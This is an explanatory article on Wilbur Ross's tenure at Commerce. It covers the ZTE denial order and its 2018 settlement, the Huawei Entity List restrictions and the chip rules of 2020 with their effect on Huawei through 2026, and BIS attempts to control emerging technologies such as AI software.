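# Wilbur Ross and US export controls on Huawei and emerging technologies

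## Wilbur Ross, the Commerce Department's powers and the ZTE case

Wilbur Ross is an American investor who served as US Secretary of Commerce under Donald Trump from February 2017 to January 2021. He ran the bankruptcy practice of the bank N M Rothschild & Sons in New York, then in 2000 founded WL Ross & Co, which bought failing companies in steel, coal, textiles and telecommunications, restructured them and sold them at a profit. The Senate confirmed him on 27 February 2017 by 72 votes to 27. As secretary, he oversaw the agency that runs most US export controls. Over the next four years, that agency cut or restricted American sales to several of China's largest technology companies, starting with ZTE, a maker of phones and network equipment based in Shenzhen.

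### How the department controls exports

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) licenses exports of goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, and investigates illegal ones. Its rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). An item is "subject to the EAR" if US export law covers it, which can be the case even when the item is abroad. For example, an American chip in a Shenzhen warehouse is still subject to the EAR, and a Chinese company that sends it to Tehran can break American law.

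Most exports don't need a licence, which is permission from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) for a particular transaction. BIS can require one because of what the item is, and its Commerce Control List gives the items that need a licence for some destinations, each with a classification number. BIS can also require a licence for any item going to a particular recipient by adding that recipient to the Entity List. The seller then has to apply, and BIS judges the application under a stated policy. The strictest common policy is a presumption of denial, under which BIS refuses unless the applicant shows good reason to approve.

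An Entity List entry is not a complete ban. BIS can approve individual sales or issue a temporary general licence, which permits specified dealings with the listed company for a limited time without individual applications.

A denial order is a penalty for breaking the rules and is much more restrictive. The U.S. Department of Commerce, in *Secretary Ross Announces Activation of ZTE Denial Order* (2018), described it as a prohibition on taking part in any way in any transaction subject to the EAR. It binds both the company and everyone who might deal with it. The assistant secretary for export enforcement, an official several steps below the secretary, has the power to issue one. ZTE came under both instruments within about two years, and they affected its business very differently.

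### ZTE's sales to Iran and North Korea

In 2010 ZTE began bidding to build phone networks in Iran. The work needed American components that US sanctions barred from the country. The U.S. Department of Justice described ZTE's scheme in *ZTE Corporation Agrees to Plead Guilty and Pay Over $430.4 Million* (2017). ZTE's managers planned to use "isolation companies", firms that would buy the American parts so that the purchases could not be traced to ZTE. The first, Beijing 8 Star, signed the Iranian contracts, but ZTE bought and shipped the goods itself, packing them among its own equipment and leaving them off the customs forms. ZTE paused the trade after a Reuters article exposed it in March 2012. By November 2013, with a federal investigation under way, the company had resumed its Iranian business, and the shipments continued until January 2016.

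The Justice Department put the value of the American goods that went to Iran at about $32 million. The Wisconsin Project's *Letting ZTE Off the Hook, Again* (2018) put it at more than $2 billion, citing Treasury's settlement with the company. ZTE also made 283 shipments of controlled items to North Korea, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Secretary of Commerce Wilbur L. Ross, Jr. Announces $1.19 Billion Penalty* (2017). The cover-up probably hurt the company as much with investigators as the sales did. In early 2016 ZTE assigned 13 employees to remove everything about the later Iranian business from its databases. Their emails were automatically deleted every night, and each of them signed a secrecy agreement with a penalty of one million renminbi, about $150,000. ZTE's outside lawyers, who knew nothing of this, passed its false assurances on to the government.

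BIS put ZTE on the Entity List in March 2016, under the Obama administration. The entry required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, which could have crippled the company, but BIS issued a temporary general licence and, as Fortune (2017) reported, extended it several times. ZTE therefore kept buying from its American suppliers for a year, while the listing put pressure on it to settle.

Ross announced the ZTE settlement on 7 March 2017, saying "the games are over". He had little to do with its terms. ZTE had signed on 2 March, two days after he was sworn in, following a five-year investigation by career staff, whom he thanked. ZTE admitted 380 violations and accepted penalties of $1.19 billion: $661 million to BIS, about $430 million in criminal fines and forfeiture, and about $101 million to the Treasury. It had to pay $892 million outright. BIS suspended the other $300 million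 and a seven-year denial order for seven years, but could activate either if ZTE broke the settlement's terms, which included telling BIS the truth.

### The false letters and the ban of April 2018

ZTE then lied about whether it had disciplined the staff responsible, a trivial matter next to the Iranian contracts. In November 2016, during the settlement talks, its lawyers told the government by letter that the company was disciplining them. In July 2017, while on probation, ZTE wrote that it had carried out the measures against nine named employees. The two letters covered 39 people. On 2 February 2018 BIS asked for their pay and bonus records. ZTE sent out the letters of reprimand it had described in 2016 only about a month after that request, and on 6 March its lawyers admitted by telephone that it had made false statements. All but one of the employees concerned had received a 2016 bonus.

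ZTE asked for time to investigate. It also asked why any company would risk a penalty that would "effectively destroy" it to avoid sending some letters and docking some bonuses. The question is fair, and it suggests muddle as much as deceit. The Bureau of Industry and Security replied in its *Order Activating Suspended Denial Order Relating to Zhongxing Telecommunications Equipment Corporation*, dated 15 April 2018. Richard Majauskas, the acting assistant secretary who signed it, wrote that ZTE had taken irrational risks throughout the investigation, so the irrationality of this one was no excuse. He also considered the milder penalty of collecting the suspended $300 million, but rejected it. He reasoned that paying $892 million had not made ZTE truthful, and paying about a third more was unlikely to.

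Majauskas signed the order, which described the decision as within his discretion, but Ross later said the choice was his own. "I chose to do the stronger of the two remedies," Ross told CNBC on 24 May, adding that the staff had recommended taking the $300 million. If that account is right, the order's reasons for rejecting the smaller penalty were also reasons for rejecting the staff's advice. In *Government Professionals (Staff) Recommended a Lesser Monetary Penalty*, the law firm MassPoint wrote that the staff's advice should perhaps have been followed, and pointed out that BIS could have collected the money in April and kept the ban in reserve. The objection has force, because once the government carries out a threat of that size, it must decide whether it really wants to put the company out of business.

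The order was to run until 13 March 2025. It barred ZTE from buying, receiving, using, financing or servicing anything exported from the United States and subject to the EAR, and from applying for a licence to do so. It barred everyone else from supplying such items to ZTE or helping it to get them. The law firm Wiley noted in *Commerce Suspends Export Privileges of Chinese Telecom Giant ZTE* (2018) that the ban covered off-the-shelf parts and commercial software. Another firm, Foley Hoag, told its clients that ZTE could not avoid the ban by buying components already outside the United States, because the order applied to sellers worldwide.

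American companies supplied an estimated 25 to 30 per cent of the components in ZTE's products, including Qualcomm's chips and Corning's glass, according to an analysis on the legal site JD Supra. ZTE could not ship phones without these parts. ZTE (2018) protested on 20 April that it had spent more than $50 million on export compliance in 2017 and trained over 65,000 employees. On 9 May, 24 days into the ban, its chairman wrote in ZTE's *Inside Information Announcement* (2018) to the Hong Kong stock exchange that "the major operating activities of the Company have ceased".

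At BIS's annual conference that month, Ross said in *Prepared Remarks for Secretary Wilbur Ross* that the case proved that "China remains dependent on U.S. technology in a number of areas", and that diligent enforcement could have a major international impact. The events of April and May confirmed both points. Ross was also treating a penalty for lying to investigators as evidence about the balance of technological power between the two countries, a subject the order does not address.

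### Trump's intervention and the June settlement

On 13 May 2018 Trump wrote on Twitter that he and Xi Jinping were working to get ZTE "back into business, fast". He said too many jobs in China had been lost and the "Commerce Department has been instructed to get it done!" Speaking at the National Press Club the next day, Ross tried to maintain the department's April position that the ban was unrelated to trade. He called the case "an enforcement action separate from trade", the Washington Examiner reported, and said the department would explore "alternative remedies". Within hours Trump wrote that the ZTE matter was "reflective of the larger trade deal we are negotiating with China".

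Ross's alternative was to put American overseers inside the company. Caixin Global's *U.S. Compliance Team Could Be Part of New ZTE Punishment* (2018) quoted him on "implanting people of our choosing" who would report back to Commerce. That idea became central to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Superseding Settlement Agreement*, which the two sides signed on 7 June 2018 to replace the 2017 terms.

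| | March 2017 settlement | June 2018 settlement |
|---|---|---|
| Civil penalty to BIS | $661 million | $1.761 billion, including $361 million already paid |
| Part of it suspended | $300 million | $400 million, held in escrow at a US bank |
| Suspended denial order | 7 years | 10 years |
| Oversight | Court monitor for 3 years | Court monitor, plus a coordinator of BIS's choosing for 10 years |
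| Audit reports | 6 | 9 |
| Management | Departure of four officials, under the plea agreement | Both boards replaced, and all senior leaders from senior vice president up dismissed |

The new cash payment was $1 billion; the $1.4 billion in the headlines includes the escrow. Including the $892 million from 2017, ZTE paid about $1.89 billion.

The new element was the special compliance coordinator, whom BIS picked. ZTE paid for the coordinator and a staff that both sides expected to number at least six. The coordinator reported equally to BIS and to ZTE's chief executive and board, and had access to all personnel, records and systems bearing on export compliance. ZTE could not withhold them as legally privileged. It also had to disclose the Chinese government's ownership stakes in it and accept American checks inside China on where goods ended up, and it gave up any right to appeal if BIS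 brought the ban back. In August the department gave the job to Roscoe Howard, a former federal prosecutor, and said he would have "unprecedented access across the company" (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2018).

ZTE paid the $1 billion in June and put the $400 million in escrow in July. On 13 July, Majauskas signed the order ending the seven-year denial of export privileges after 89 days.

Congress had meanwhile tried to stop this. Republican senators Tom Cotton and Marco Rubio and Democratic senators Chuck Schumer and Chris Van Hollen led a push to write the ban back into law through the annual defence bill. Senator Mark Warner, a co-sponsor, said in *Warner Statement on Senate Passage of Annual Defense Bill* (2018) that the amendment would automatically reinstate the restrictions once the bill became law. The Senate passed the bill on 18 June by 85 votes to 10. Newspapers called the vote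 a rebuke to Trump, and it was one, though the Benton Institute noted in *Senate Rebukes Trump With Vote to Reinstate ZTE Sales Ban* that senators were voting on the whole of a must-pass defence bill. The White House opposed the amendment, and the House had passed a milder provision, limited to government purchasing. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the Senate's version, which let ZTE keep its suppliers.

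### Law enforcement or a bargaining chip

Ross defended the settlement as a tougher punishment than the one it replaced. He told CNBC that it had brought a $17 billion company "to its knees" (MPR News, 2018), and Fortune's *China's ZTE to Pay $1.4 Billion U.S. Fine* (2018) quoted him as saying "we still retain the power to shut them down again". In *Remarks by U.S. Commerce Secretary Wilbur L. Ross*, delivered to the 2019 BIS conference, he called ZTE "the most monitored corporation in BIS history", with one full-time monitor from Commerce and another from the court.

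Critics in both parties thought the president had traded away a law-enforcement penalty. Thirty-three Senate Democrats wrote to Trump on 15 May that "bargaining away law enforcement power" over ZTE blurred a historically sharp line between export enforcement and routine trade decisions. The Wisconsin Project expected other companies and governments to seek the same treatment. Ross answered in June that his role in the China trade talks was "quite separate and apart from enforcement", as FreightWaves reported in *White House sending mixed messages on ZTE deal*. Treasury Secretary Steven Mnuchin told senators there was no quid pro quo.

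Ross has the stronger case on the terms of the June agreement. The Wisconsin Project's main complaint about the 2017 settlement was that it left the same people in charge, since all but one of ZTE's 14 directors had served on the board during the Iranian scheme. The June agreement removed them. BIS had also concluded in April that ZTE could not be trusted to report on itself, and the agreement addressed this with a resident monitor, which is a more direct remedy than a fine of any size.

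The claim that trade had nothing to do with the ZTE deal is much harder to accept. BIS had let ZTE make a further submission after the ban, so there was a formal way to reconsider the case, but Trump publicly gave the instruction to find a way out, citing jobs in China. A day later he tied it to the trade talks. One analyst, writing for Brookings, doubted that Congress would undo the deal because it was part of a larger negotiation over trade, investment and North Korea. Some critics of the deal also wanted to use the penalty, which was for false statements, for other purposes. Rubio, quoted by MassPoint, wanted to keep the ban partly as a chance to "impose a real cost on China" for the rest of its conduct.

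By May 2018 the Justice Department had opened a criminal investigation into whether Huawei, ZTE's larger rival, had broken the same Iran sanctions. The Wisconsin Project warned that month that this case too could get caught up in the trade dispute.

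## How the Huawei listing worked and how it was tightened in 2020

On 16 May 2019, a year after ZTE's ban, BIS added Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, to the Entity List. The listing had no end date and came with no fine or settlement, whereas ZTE's ban was a fixed-length penalty for breaking the terms of a settlement.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) covered Huawei and 68 affiliates in 26 destinations, including HiSilicon, the subsidiary that designs Huawei's chips. Suppliers needed a licence for every item subject to the Export Administration Regulations, and BIS would review applications under a presumption of denial. BIS included the affiliates because it expected that Huawei would otherwise buy through them. It added 46 more in August 2019 and another 38 a year later, which brought the total number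 of affiliates to 152.

The decision formally belonged to the End-User Review Committee, not to Ross. Commerce chairs the committee, which also includes officials from State, Defense, Energy and, where appropriate, the Treasury. A majority can add a company to the list, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. Any single department can therefore keep a company on the list, so an administration that wants to ease the pressure will find it simpler to grant licences than to remove the company.

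The committee needed reasonable cause to believe, based on specific facts, that Huawei had acted against American security or foreign policy interests or might do so. It mainly cited a 13-count federal indictment in New York, in which prosecutors alleged that Huawei had supplied American goods, technology and banking services to Iran without permission and had deceived the Treasury office that enforces sanctions. In his announcement, which Evertiq quoted, Ross described a broader aim of preventing "foreign owned entities" from using American technology in ways that might undermine US security or foreign policy.

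The two grounds are legally compatible because the committee's test covers both past conduct and future risk. But a company can settle a sanctions case, as ZTE did, while no settlement would stop Huawei from being a Chinese company with access to American technology.

### The temporary licence and the G20 promise

Four days after the listing, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce Issues Limited Exemptions on Huawei Products* (2019) announced a 90-day temporary general licence from BIS. It allowed suppliers to keep existing networks running, support phones that people already owned and carry out security research. Ross said this would give network operators time to make other arrangements. The licence did not cover new products. For example, Google could update Huawei phones that were on sale before the listing but could not supply its apps for later models.

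The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) kept extending the 90-day licence, which lasted almost 15 months in total. In March 2020 it asked the public whether to keep extending it, and received 25 comments. All 13 companies and trade associations that replied supported the licence, while the 12 individual or anonymous commenters were hostile to Huawei, the licence or the department. The rural operators' association said that as many as a quarter of rural American carriers were using Huawei equipment, and although Congress had authorised $1 billion to replace Huawei and ZTE equipment, the work was technically difficult. BIS let the licence expire in August 2020 and kept only the permission for security research, as it explained in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

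A week after the listing, Trump said that Huawei might become part of a trade deal with China, which critics of the ZTE settlement had feared. In June 2019, after meeting Xi Jinping at the G20 summit in Osaka, he made a larger exception, announcing that American companies could sell equipment to Huawei if the equipment raised no great national security problem.

Ross had to turn that promise into a licensing policy. At BIS's conference in July, he said the department would "issue licenses where there is no threat to U.S. national security", but that Huawei would stay on the list and the presumption of denial would remain. Within those limits, he said, the department would try not to just transfer revenue from American to foreign firms.

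That last consideration is commercial, and it makes sense for a part that Huawei could easily buy elsewhere, because refusing the licence deprives an American supplier of a sale and does Huawei very little harm. But it fits poorly with a presumption of denial, since any exporter with a foreign competitor can use it to argue for approval.

Licensing records are confidential, so outsiders could not see how BIS applied the formula until the House Foreign Affairs Committee released some figures in October 2021. Between November 2020 and April 2021, BIS approved 113 licences worth $61 billion for Huawei's suppliers, according to a Reuters report in the Malay Mail (2021). It approved another 188, worth nearly $42 billion, for suppliers to SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer. The approval rates were 69 per cent for Huawei and more than 90 per cent for SMIC, the Deccan Herald reported. Ross left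 office in January 2021, so the figures cover decisions under two administrations.

BIS called the licensing figures "an arbitrary snapshot in time", according to the law firm Barnes Richardson (2021). It later said, in a statement reported by VnExpress, that licences generally last four years and that exporters do not fully use many of them. The $61 billion is therefore a ceiling on sales, or about $15 billion a year, and actual shipments could be much lower. Even so, BIS was approving more than two-thirds of applications despite the "presumption of denial", partly because of an exception for older technology that it wrote into the rules in August 2020.

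### Closing the gap for chips made abroad

The 2019 listing required licences for items subject to the EAR, but most chips made outside the United States were not, so Huawei kept an important source of supply. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) describes the two ways in which US law already covered foreign-made goods. The law covered products containing more than a set share of controlled American content, usually 25 per cent by value for sales to China. Under the foreign direct product rule, it also covered some goods that foreign companies had made directly from American technology or software, in sensitive categories such as military and satellite items.

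Under the 2019 rules, Huawei could generally buy two kinds of phone processor without anyone needing a licence. HiSilicon designed one kind with American software, and TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry that makes chips to other companies' designs, manufactured it on American equipment. MediaTek, a Taiwanese chip designer, also had its processors made by TSMC but offered them to any phone maker. Both kinds contained too little American content to require a licence, and ordinary phone processors did not fall into the sensitive categories. An American company shipping a similar chip from the United States did need a licence, so the listing at first gave Taiwanese suppliers an advantage over American ones.

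In May 2020 BIS wrote a new version of the foreign direct product rule for Huawei and its listed affiliates. It covered a chip made abroad if two conditions held:

- the factory used essential equipment that was itself a product of specified American technology or software
- Huawei or a listed affiliate had produced or developed the design, or the technology or software behind it

HiSilicon's processor met both conditions, so TSMC now needed a licence to supply it to Huawei. Chips already in production on 15 May could still be shipped until 14 September. Designs that HiSilicon created with specified American software also became subject to the EAR. MediaTek's processor met only the condition about equipment, so Huawei could still buy it.

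Huawei turned to other suppliers. Ross told Fox Business that the May restrictions "led them to do some evasive measures" and that "they were going through third parties", TechCentral reported. However, BIS wrote in its notice that Huawei might be obtaining items that were not subject to the EAR, and buying those broke no American rule. The May restrictions applied to chips that Huawei designed, so it could still buy chips designed by other companies.

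From 17 August, the new rule extended the controls to chips from factories using the specified equipment "no matter from whose design". The seller needed a licence if it knew that Huawei was a party to the sale, or that the chip would go into a part or device that Huawei made, bought or ordered. MediaTek's off-the-shelf processor now faced the same licence requirement as HiSilicon's.

BIS also had practical reasons for the change. Many chips combine design work from several companies, which made it hard for a manufacturer to decide whether a chip counted as Huawei's. American suppliers also had a legitimate complaint that foreign competitors could sell Huawei comparable products without a licence. BIS rejected a request to exempt certain chips made with processes available since 2011 or earlier, because the government wanted to review every transaction.

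BIS did make one concession by agreeing to consider licences case by case for foreign-made items capable of supporting only 4G or older telecommunications equipment and devices. In November 2020 Qualcomm received permission to sell Huawei 4G phone chips. Huawei could therefore stay in the phone business, but without the 5G processors that its competitors were using. The policy was narrower than Ross suggested in the Fox Business remarks that TechCentral reported, where he described all use of American software or chipmaking equipment as "banned" and in need of a licence.

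### Military buyers and SMIC

In April 2020 BIS also widened its military end-user rule, a change that mattered well beyond Huawei. Exporters already needed licences to send certain goods to China for military uses. Now they also needed them when the buyer was a military end user, even if the sale had a civilian purpose. The definition of a military end user included companies whose activities supported military uses, and BIS added more everyday electronics to the list of goods covered. Exporters therefore had to find out much more about their Chinese customers.

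On 18 December BIS added SMIC to the Entity List, citing its links to China's defence industry and military-civil fusion, the Chinese policy of sharing technology between civilian industry and the armed forces. BIS would presume denial of licences for items uniquely required to make chips of 10 nanometres and below, and would review other applications case by case. Nanometre figures label generations of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers mean more advanced chips.

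"Uniquely required" excluded a lot of equipment, because chipmakers can use many of the same machines for several generations of chips. An American toolmaker could seek case-by-case approval for a machine that SMIC wanted for older chips, even if the machine could also help make newer ones. The approval rate of more than 90 per cent for SMIC's suppliers covers the months around this listing.

### What happened to Huawei and its suppliers

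Huawei's *Media Statement Regarding the U.S. Department of Commerce* (2019), issued on the day of the listing, predicted "significant economic harm" to its American suppliers and consequences for tens of thousands of American jobs. Huawei had an obvious interest in predicting harm, but some of it came quickly. In June 2019 the American chipmaker Broadcom cut its annual sales forecast by $2 billion, citing trade tensions and the restrictions on Huawei. Suppliers later regained some of this business through licences. The amount is hard to establish because the released figures show only what BIS permitted, not how much companies sold.

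Huawei kept growing for more than a year after the listing. Its revenue rose from about 859 billion yuan in 2019 to a record 891 billion in 2020, then fell 29 per cent to about 637 billion in 2021. Stockpiled chips delayed the effect of losing access to foreign foundries, but the timing suggests that this loss hurt Huawei much more than the original listing had.

The phone business suffered most. Huawei shipped about 240 million phones in 2019 and, by industry estimates, roughly 35 million in 2021. Some of the decline came from the sale of its Honor brand in November 2020, but Huawei sold Honor because of the restrictions. Huawei's chairman, Eric Xu, expected phone revenue to fall by at least $30 billion to $40 billion in 2021.

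In August 2023 Huawei returned to the high end of the market with the Mate 60 Pro. SMIC made the phone's HiSilicon processor with 7-nanometre technology, without the extreme ultraviolet machines that other leading foundries used for their most advanced chips. The achievement surprised many people in Washington, but the processor was a manufacturing generation behind the 5-nanometre one that TSMC had made for Huawei in 2020, before Huawei lost access to that technology.

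Its business has recovered nonetheless. Huawei (2026) reported net profit of 68 billion yuan for 2025 on revenue of 880.9 billion yuan, about $126 billion. Revenue was slightly below the 2020 record, even before allowing for inflation. Huawei also regained first place in the Chinese phone market in 2025, according to eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025* (2026). In the first half of 2026 revenue rose 9.6 per cent, to 467.8 billion yuan, but profit fell 36 per cent. Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* attributed the fall mainly to record research spending and more expensive components. Huawei's phone shipments were still growing in the third quarter, when the Chinese market shrank by 15.4 per cent, according to TechNode's *Huawei grows as China’s smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026).

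### Did the controls delay Huawei or strengthen it?

Jensen Huang, chief executive of the American chipmaker Nvidia, has argued that export controls strengthened Huawei. In May 2025 he called the controls on AI chips a failure and said they had given Chinese companies the motivation and government support to develop faster. Huang has a commercial interest in this argument because the controls reduce Nvidia's sales. He was speaking mainly about restrictions that the Biden administration introduced in 2022, after Ross had left office, but the same reasoning could apply to the earlier Huawei rules. Huawei had little commercial reason to rely on a less capable Chinese foundry while it could buy advanced chips from TSMC, but after September 2020 it had few other options.

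Huawei's Ascend AI chips are the best evidence for this view. The company expected revenue from them to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to about $12 billion in 2026, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Ben's Bites' *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026*. It planned to ship around 750,000 of its new Ascend 950PR chips in 2026, according to people with knowledge of the plans cited by RTHK (2026). ByteDance and Alibaba intended to order them, partly because the new chip worked better with CUDA, the software that developers use to program Nvidia's chips. This compatibility matters because the cost of rewriting software had been one of Nvidia's main protections against competitors.

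Some of this growth reflects Nvidia's absence. Washington blocks sales of Nvidia's most advanced chips to China, and Beijing may have discouraged purchases of others. Under those conditions, Huawei can sell many chips without matching Nvidia's technology.

American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best in late 2025, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank. McGuire calculated from Nvidia's and Huawei's published plans that the ratio would reach 17 by late 2027. The Commerce Department projected that Huawei would make up to 200,000 AI chips in 2025, while people familiar with the company's plans told reporters it would make 300,000 to 400,000. McGuire found that even with 800,000 chips, well above any public estimate, Huawei would have produced only about 5 per cent of Nvidia's total computing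 power.

David Feith, a former State Department official, cited a newer estimate in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs* (2026). The Institute for Progress, another think tank, calculated that Huawei would produce about 1 to 2 per cent as much advanced AI computing capacity as the United States in 2026.

Feith also answered the claim that controls create Chinese competitors. He said that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and high-speed rail without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the restrictions on chips. China would therefore probably have tried to build its own chip industry anyway. But Feith's evidence does not rebut Huang's argument on a narrower point, where it is persuasive, that Huawei would have put less money and engineering effort into the project if TSMC had remained available.

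The controls also failed to stop all of TSMC's production for Huawei. McGuire wrote that TSMC illicitly made nearly three million Ascend dies, the pieces of silicon inside finished chips, for Huawei in 2023 and 2024. Huawei's progress therefore looked more independent than it was, since some of the AI chips that seemed to prove China could manage without TSMC may have contained TSMC dies. The dies also show how much Huawei still valued TSMC as a supplier after losing it under the 2020 rules.

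By September 2026 Huawei was struggling to meet demand. It had raised the price of its Ascend 950DT chip by 60 per cent, citing tight component supplies, according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). The Chinese AI company DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of the chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia to run its models. DeepSeek and other leading Chinese laboratories still relied largely on Nvidia to train their models.

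## The attempt to control artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies

BIS's restrictions on Huawei and SMIC targeted particular companies. Congress had also told the government, in section 1758 of the Export Control Reform Act (ECRA), to identify new technologies so important to national security that their export should be restricted whoever the buyer was. Trump signed ECRA on 13 August 2018 as part of the defence bill that had briefly contained the ZTE ban. The act gives BIS its main legal authority. Unlike earlier export control statutes, it has no expiry date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*.

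### What section 1758 requires

Under *Title 50—War and National Defense* of the United States Code, the president leads a continuing process with Commerce, Defense, Energy, State and other departments to identify "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security and that existing controls miss. The statute does not define "emerging" or "foundational." *David Hanke Testimony* (Hanke, 2021) explains that "foundational" was meant for mature technologies that the control system had already downgraded as less sensitive, but in which American companies still had important know-how.

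Officials have to take three things into account:

- how far other countries have developed the technology
- what a control would do to its development in the United States
- whether a control would actually limit its spread abroad

Even a technology vital to the armed forces is a poor candidate for export controls if laboratories in Europe or China already have it. American controls would not keep it from anyone and would cost American companies sales.

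Once the process has identified a technology, the commerce secretary must control its export. The secretary can choose how strictly, but must at least require a licence for exports to countries under an American arms embargo. These include China, so identifying a technology generally restricts its export there. It also widens the range of foreign investments that companies must report to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which screens them for security risks. The State Department must then propose the same control to the relevant multilateral regime, a group of countries that coordinate their export controls. If the regime has not adopted the control after three years, the American government decides whether to keep it on its own.

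### The notice of November 2018

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) began with an advance notice of proposed rulemaking, a non-binding request for comments. Matthew Borman, a career official and deputy assistant secretary, signed the notice, *Review of Controls for Certain Emerging Technologies* (2018), which was published on 19 November. It listed 14 categories that might include technologies worth controlling: biotechnology, AI, navigation and timing, microprocessors, advanced computing, data analytics, quantum technology, logistics, 3D printing, robotics, brain-computer interfaces, hypersonics, advanced materials and surveillance.

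The AI category had 11 examples. Most were methods or broad fields of research: neural networks, evolutionary computation, reinforcement learning, computer vision, expert systems, speech processing, natural language processing, and planning (including scheduling and game playing). The others were audio and video manipulation (such as deepfakes), AI cloud technologies, and AI chipsets, which were the only physical product.

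BIS asked seven questions, including how to define an emerging technology, what criteria would show that one mattered to national security, where to look for candidates and which other categories to review. It also asked how far the technologies had developed in the United States and elsewhere, how controls would affect American leadership, and whether there were other approaches, such as waiting until a technology reached a certain maturity. Such basic questions suggest that the government had the list of categories before it had a method for choosing among them.

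BIS said it did not want to extend its authority to technology outside the export rules, such as fundamental research, whose results scientists ordinarily publish. That exempted a large part of AI work from the start.

### The objections and the retreat to narrow rules

BIS extended the deadline to 10 January 2019 and received 246 responses, according to *Unfinished Business* (Rafaelof, 2021), a staff report for the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission. Viski, Jones and colleagues (2020) noted in *Artificial Intelligence and Strategic Trade Controls* that more than 85 per cent of the responses concerned AI.

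The Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, called AI a "general purpose" technology with potential uses in nearly every part of the economy. A broad control on computer vision, for example, would cover a camera that inspects bottles as well as one that guides a drone. Export officials had traditionally started with a weapon and worked back to the parts and know-how needed to build it, but in 2018, as Viski and colleagues pointed out, they were starting with a technology and working forward to a possible threat. One commenter, Samuel Evans of Harvard, thought this made emerging technologies "difficult if not impossible to govern from an export control perspective".

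Controlling AI was also difficult because PyTorch and TensorFlow, two of the main software tools for building neural networks, were already open source and developers anywhere could download them.

Business groups worried about lost sales, and the Business Roundtable cited satellites as a warning. In 1999 the United States put commercial satellites under its stricter military export rules, while other countries did not. *Jeremy Pelter Testimony* (Pelter, 2021), given when Pelter was acting head of BIS, reports that the American share of world satellite manufacturing revenue fell from 63 per cent in 1996–98 to 41 per cent in 2002–05. The telecommunications slump of those years may explain part of the fall, but in a later BIS survey American space companies also reported losing sales because foreign customers avoided products covered by the rules.

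Talent was also a concern, because American law treats showing controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's country. A control on an AI method could therefore require a company to get a licence before some of its own engineers could work on it. Intel added that controls on an immature technology could slow its development and limit collaboration. In *SIA Comments on Emerging Technologies ANPRM* (2019), the Semiconductor Industry Association called on BIS to show, for any control the United States imposed alone, which military use it addressed, why it would work and why it would not harm domestic research. Two of those demands closely follow considerations Congress had already put in the statute.

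By December 2019, BIS was finishing five narrow rules rather than proposing controls on whole categories of technology, according to an internal document described in the Reuters report *U.S. initial crackdown on advanced tech exports appears more restrained than feared* (Alper, 2019). The rules covered refrigerators for quantum computers, 3D printing of explosives, a new type of transistor, chemicals for the nerve agent Novichok and single-use chambers for chemical reactions. BIS planned to propose them to international bodies before they took effect, which would probably delay them until at least mid-2021. It did not control the quantum refrigerators until September 2024.

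Exporters were relieved, but members of Congress from both parties were not. Senator Tom Cotton, who had also led the fight over ZTE, accused the department of lacking political will. Ross had told exporters in July 2019 that a new technical advisory committee would "get to work immediately" (WorldECR, *Ross links export control with US competitive advantage*, 2019). He chose its 19 members from industry and academia, and the committee first met under its new mandate in May 2020.

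### The one control on AI software

BIS treated AI differently from the other five subjects. On 6 January 2020 it imposed a control immediately and asked for comments afterwards. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addition of Software Specially Designed To Automate the Analysis of Geospatial Imagery* (2020) covered software for training deep convolutional neural networks, a type of AI model suited to images, to analyse satellite pictures and similar data. The software needed a licence only if it did all of the following:

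- gave users a graphical interface for marking objects, such as vehicles or houses, as examples
- standardised the scale, colour and rotation of the examples
- trained a network to detect the object from them
- used the trained network to find the object in other images by matching its rotational pattern

An analyst could use such a program to mark a few dozen missile launchers and then have it search a whole province for more. Exporters needed a licence for every destination except Canada, and BIS would judge applications case by case.

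Uber complained that the terms were ambiguous and might accidentally cover other software. Viski and colleagues noted that similar programs are used in medical imaging and gaming. But the control was also easy to avoid. It covered only programs that met all four conditions, so one that did the same job without a graphical interface fell outside it.

BIS used a temporary classification that it had created in 2012 for items not yet on the Commerce Control List. The classification lasts a year, and BIS can extend it twice if the government has proposed the control to a multilateral regime. The relevant regime was the Wassenaar Arrangement, whose members coordinate controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods. The members did not formally convene in 2020 because of the pandemic, and their limited talks in 2021 left too little time for the American proposal, according to the Bureau of Industry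 and Security's *Export Control Classification Number 0Y521 Series Supplement* (2022). BIS therefore extended the control to 6 January 2023.

Any further extension would have required the under secretary who heads BIS to publish a finding. CustomsMobile's June 2026 copy of the official table of temporary controls, *Supplement No. 5 to Part 774*, still gives the January 2023 date and shows no later amendment. Under BIS's rules, the software then lost its special classification, so the control appears to have lapsed after three years without any other country adopting it through Wassenaar.

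### The 37 technologies

In October 2020 Ross said the Department of Commerce had imposed controls on "more than three dozen emerging technologies". The department's *Secretary Ross Highlights Commerce Actions Supporting Strategy for Critical and Emerging Technologies* gave the total as 37 and listed them.

| Type | Number | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical weapons precursors | 24 | Chemicals used to make weapons |
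| Biological equipment | 1 | Single-use cultivation chambers |
| Chips and electronics | 3 | Microwave transistors; software for making extreme ultraviolet masks; technology for finishing 5-nanometre wafers |
| Security and surveillance software | 4 | Post-quantum cryptography; continuity-of-operation software; digital forensics tools; communications monitoring software |
| Aerospace and marine | 3 | Air-launch platforms; sub-orbital spacecraft; underwater transducers |
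| Manufacturing | 1 | Hybrid 3D printing and machining tools |
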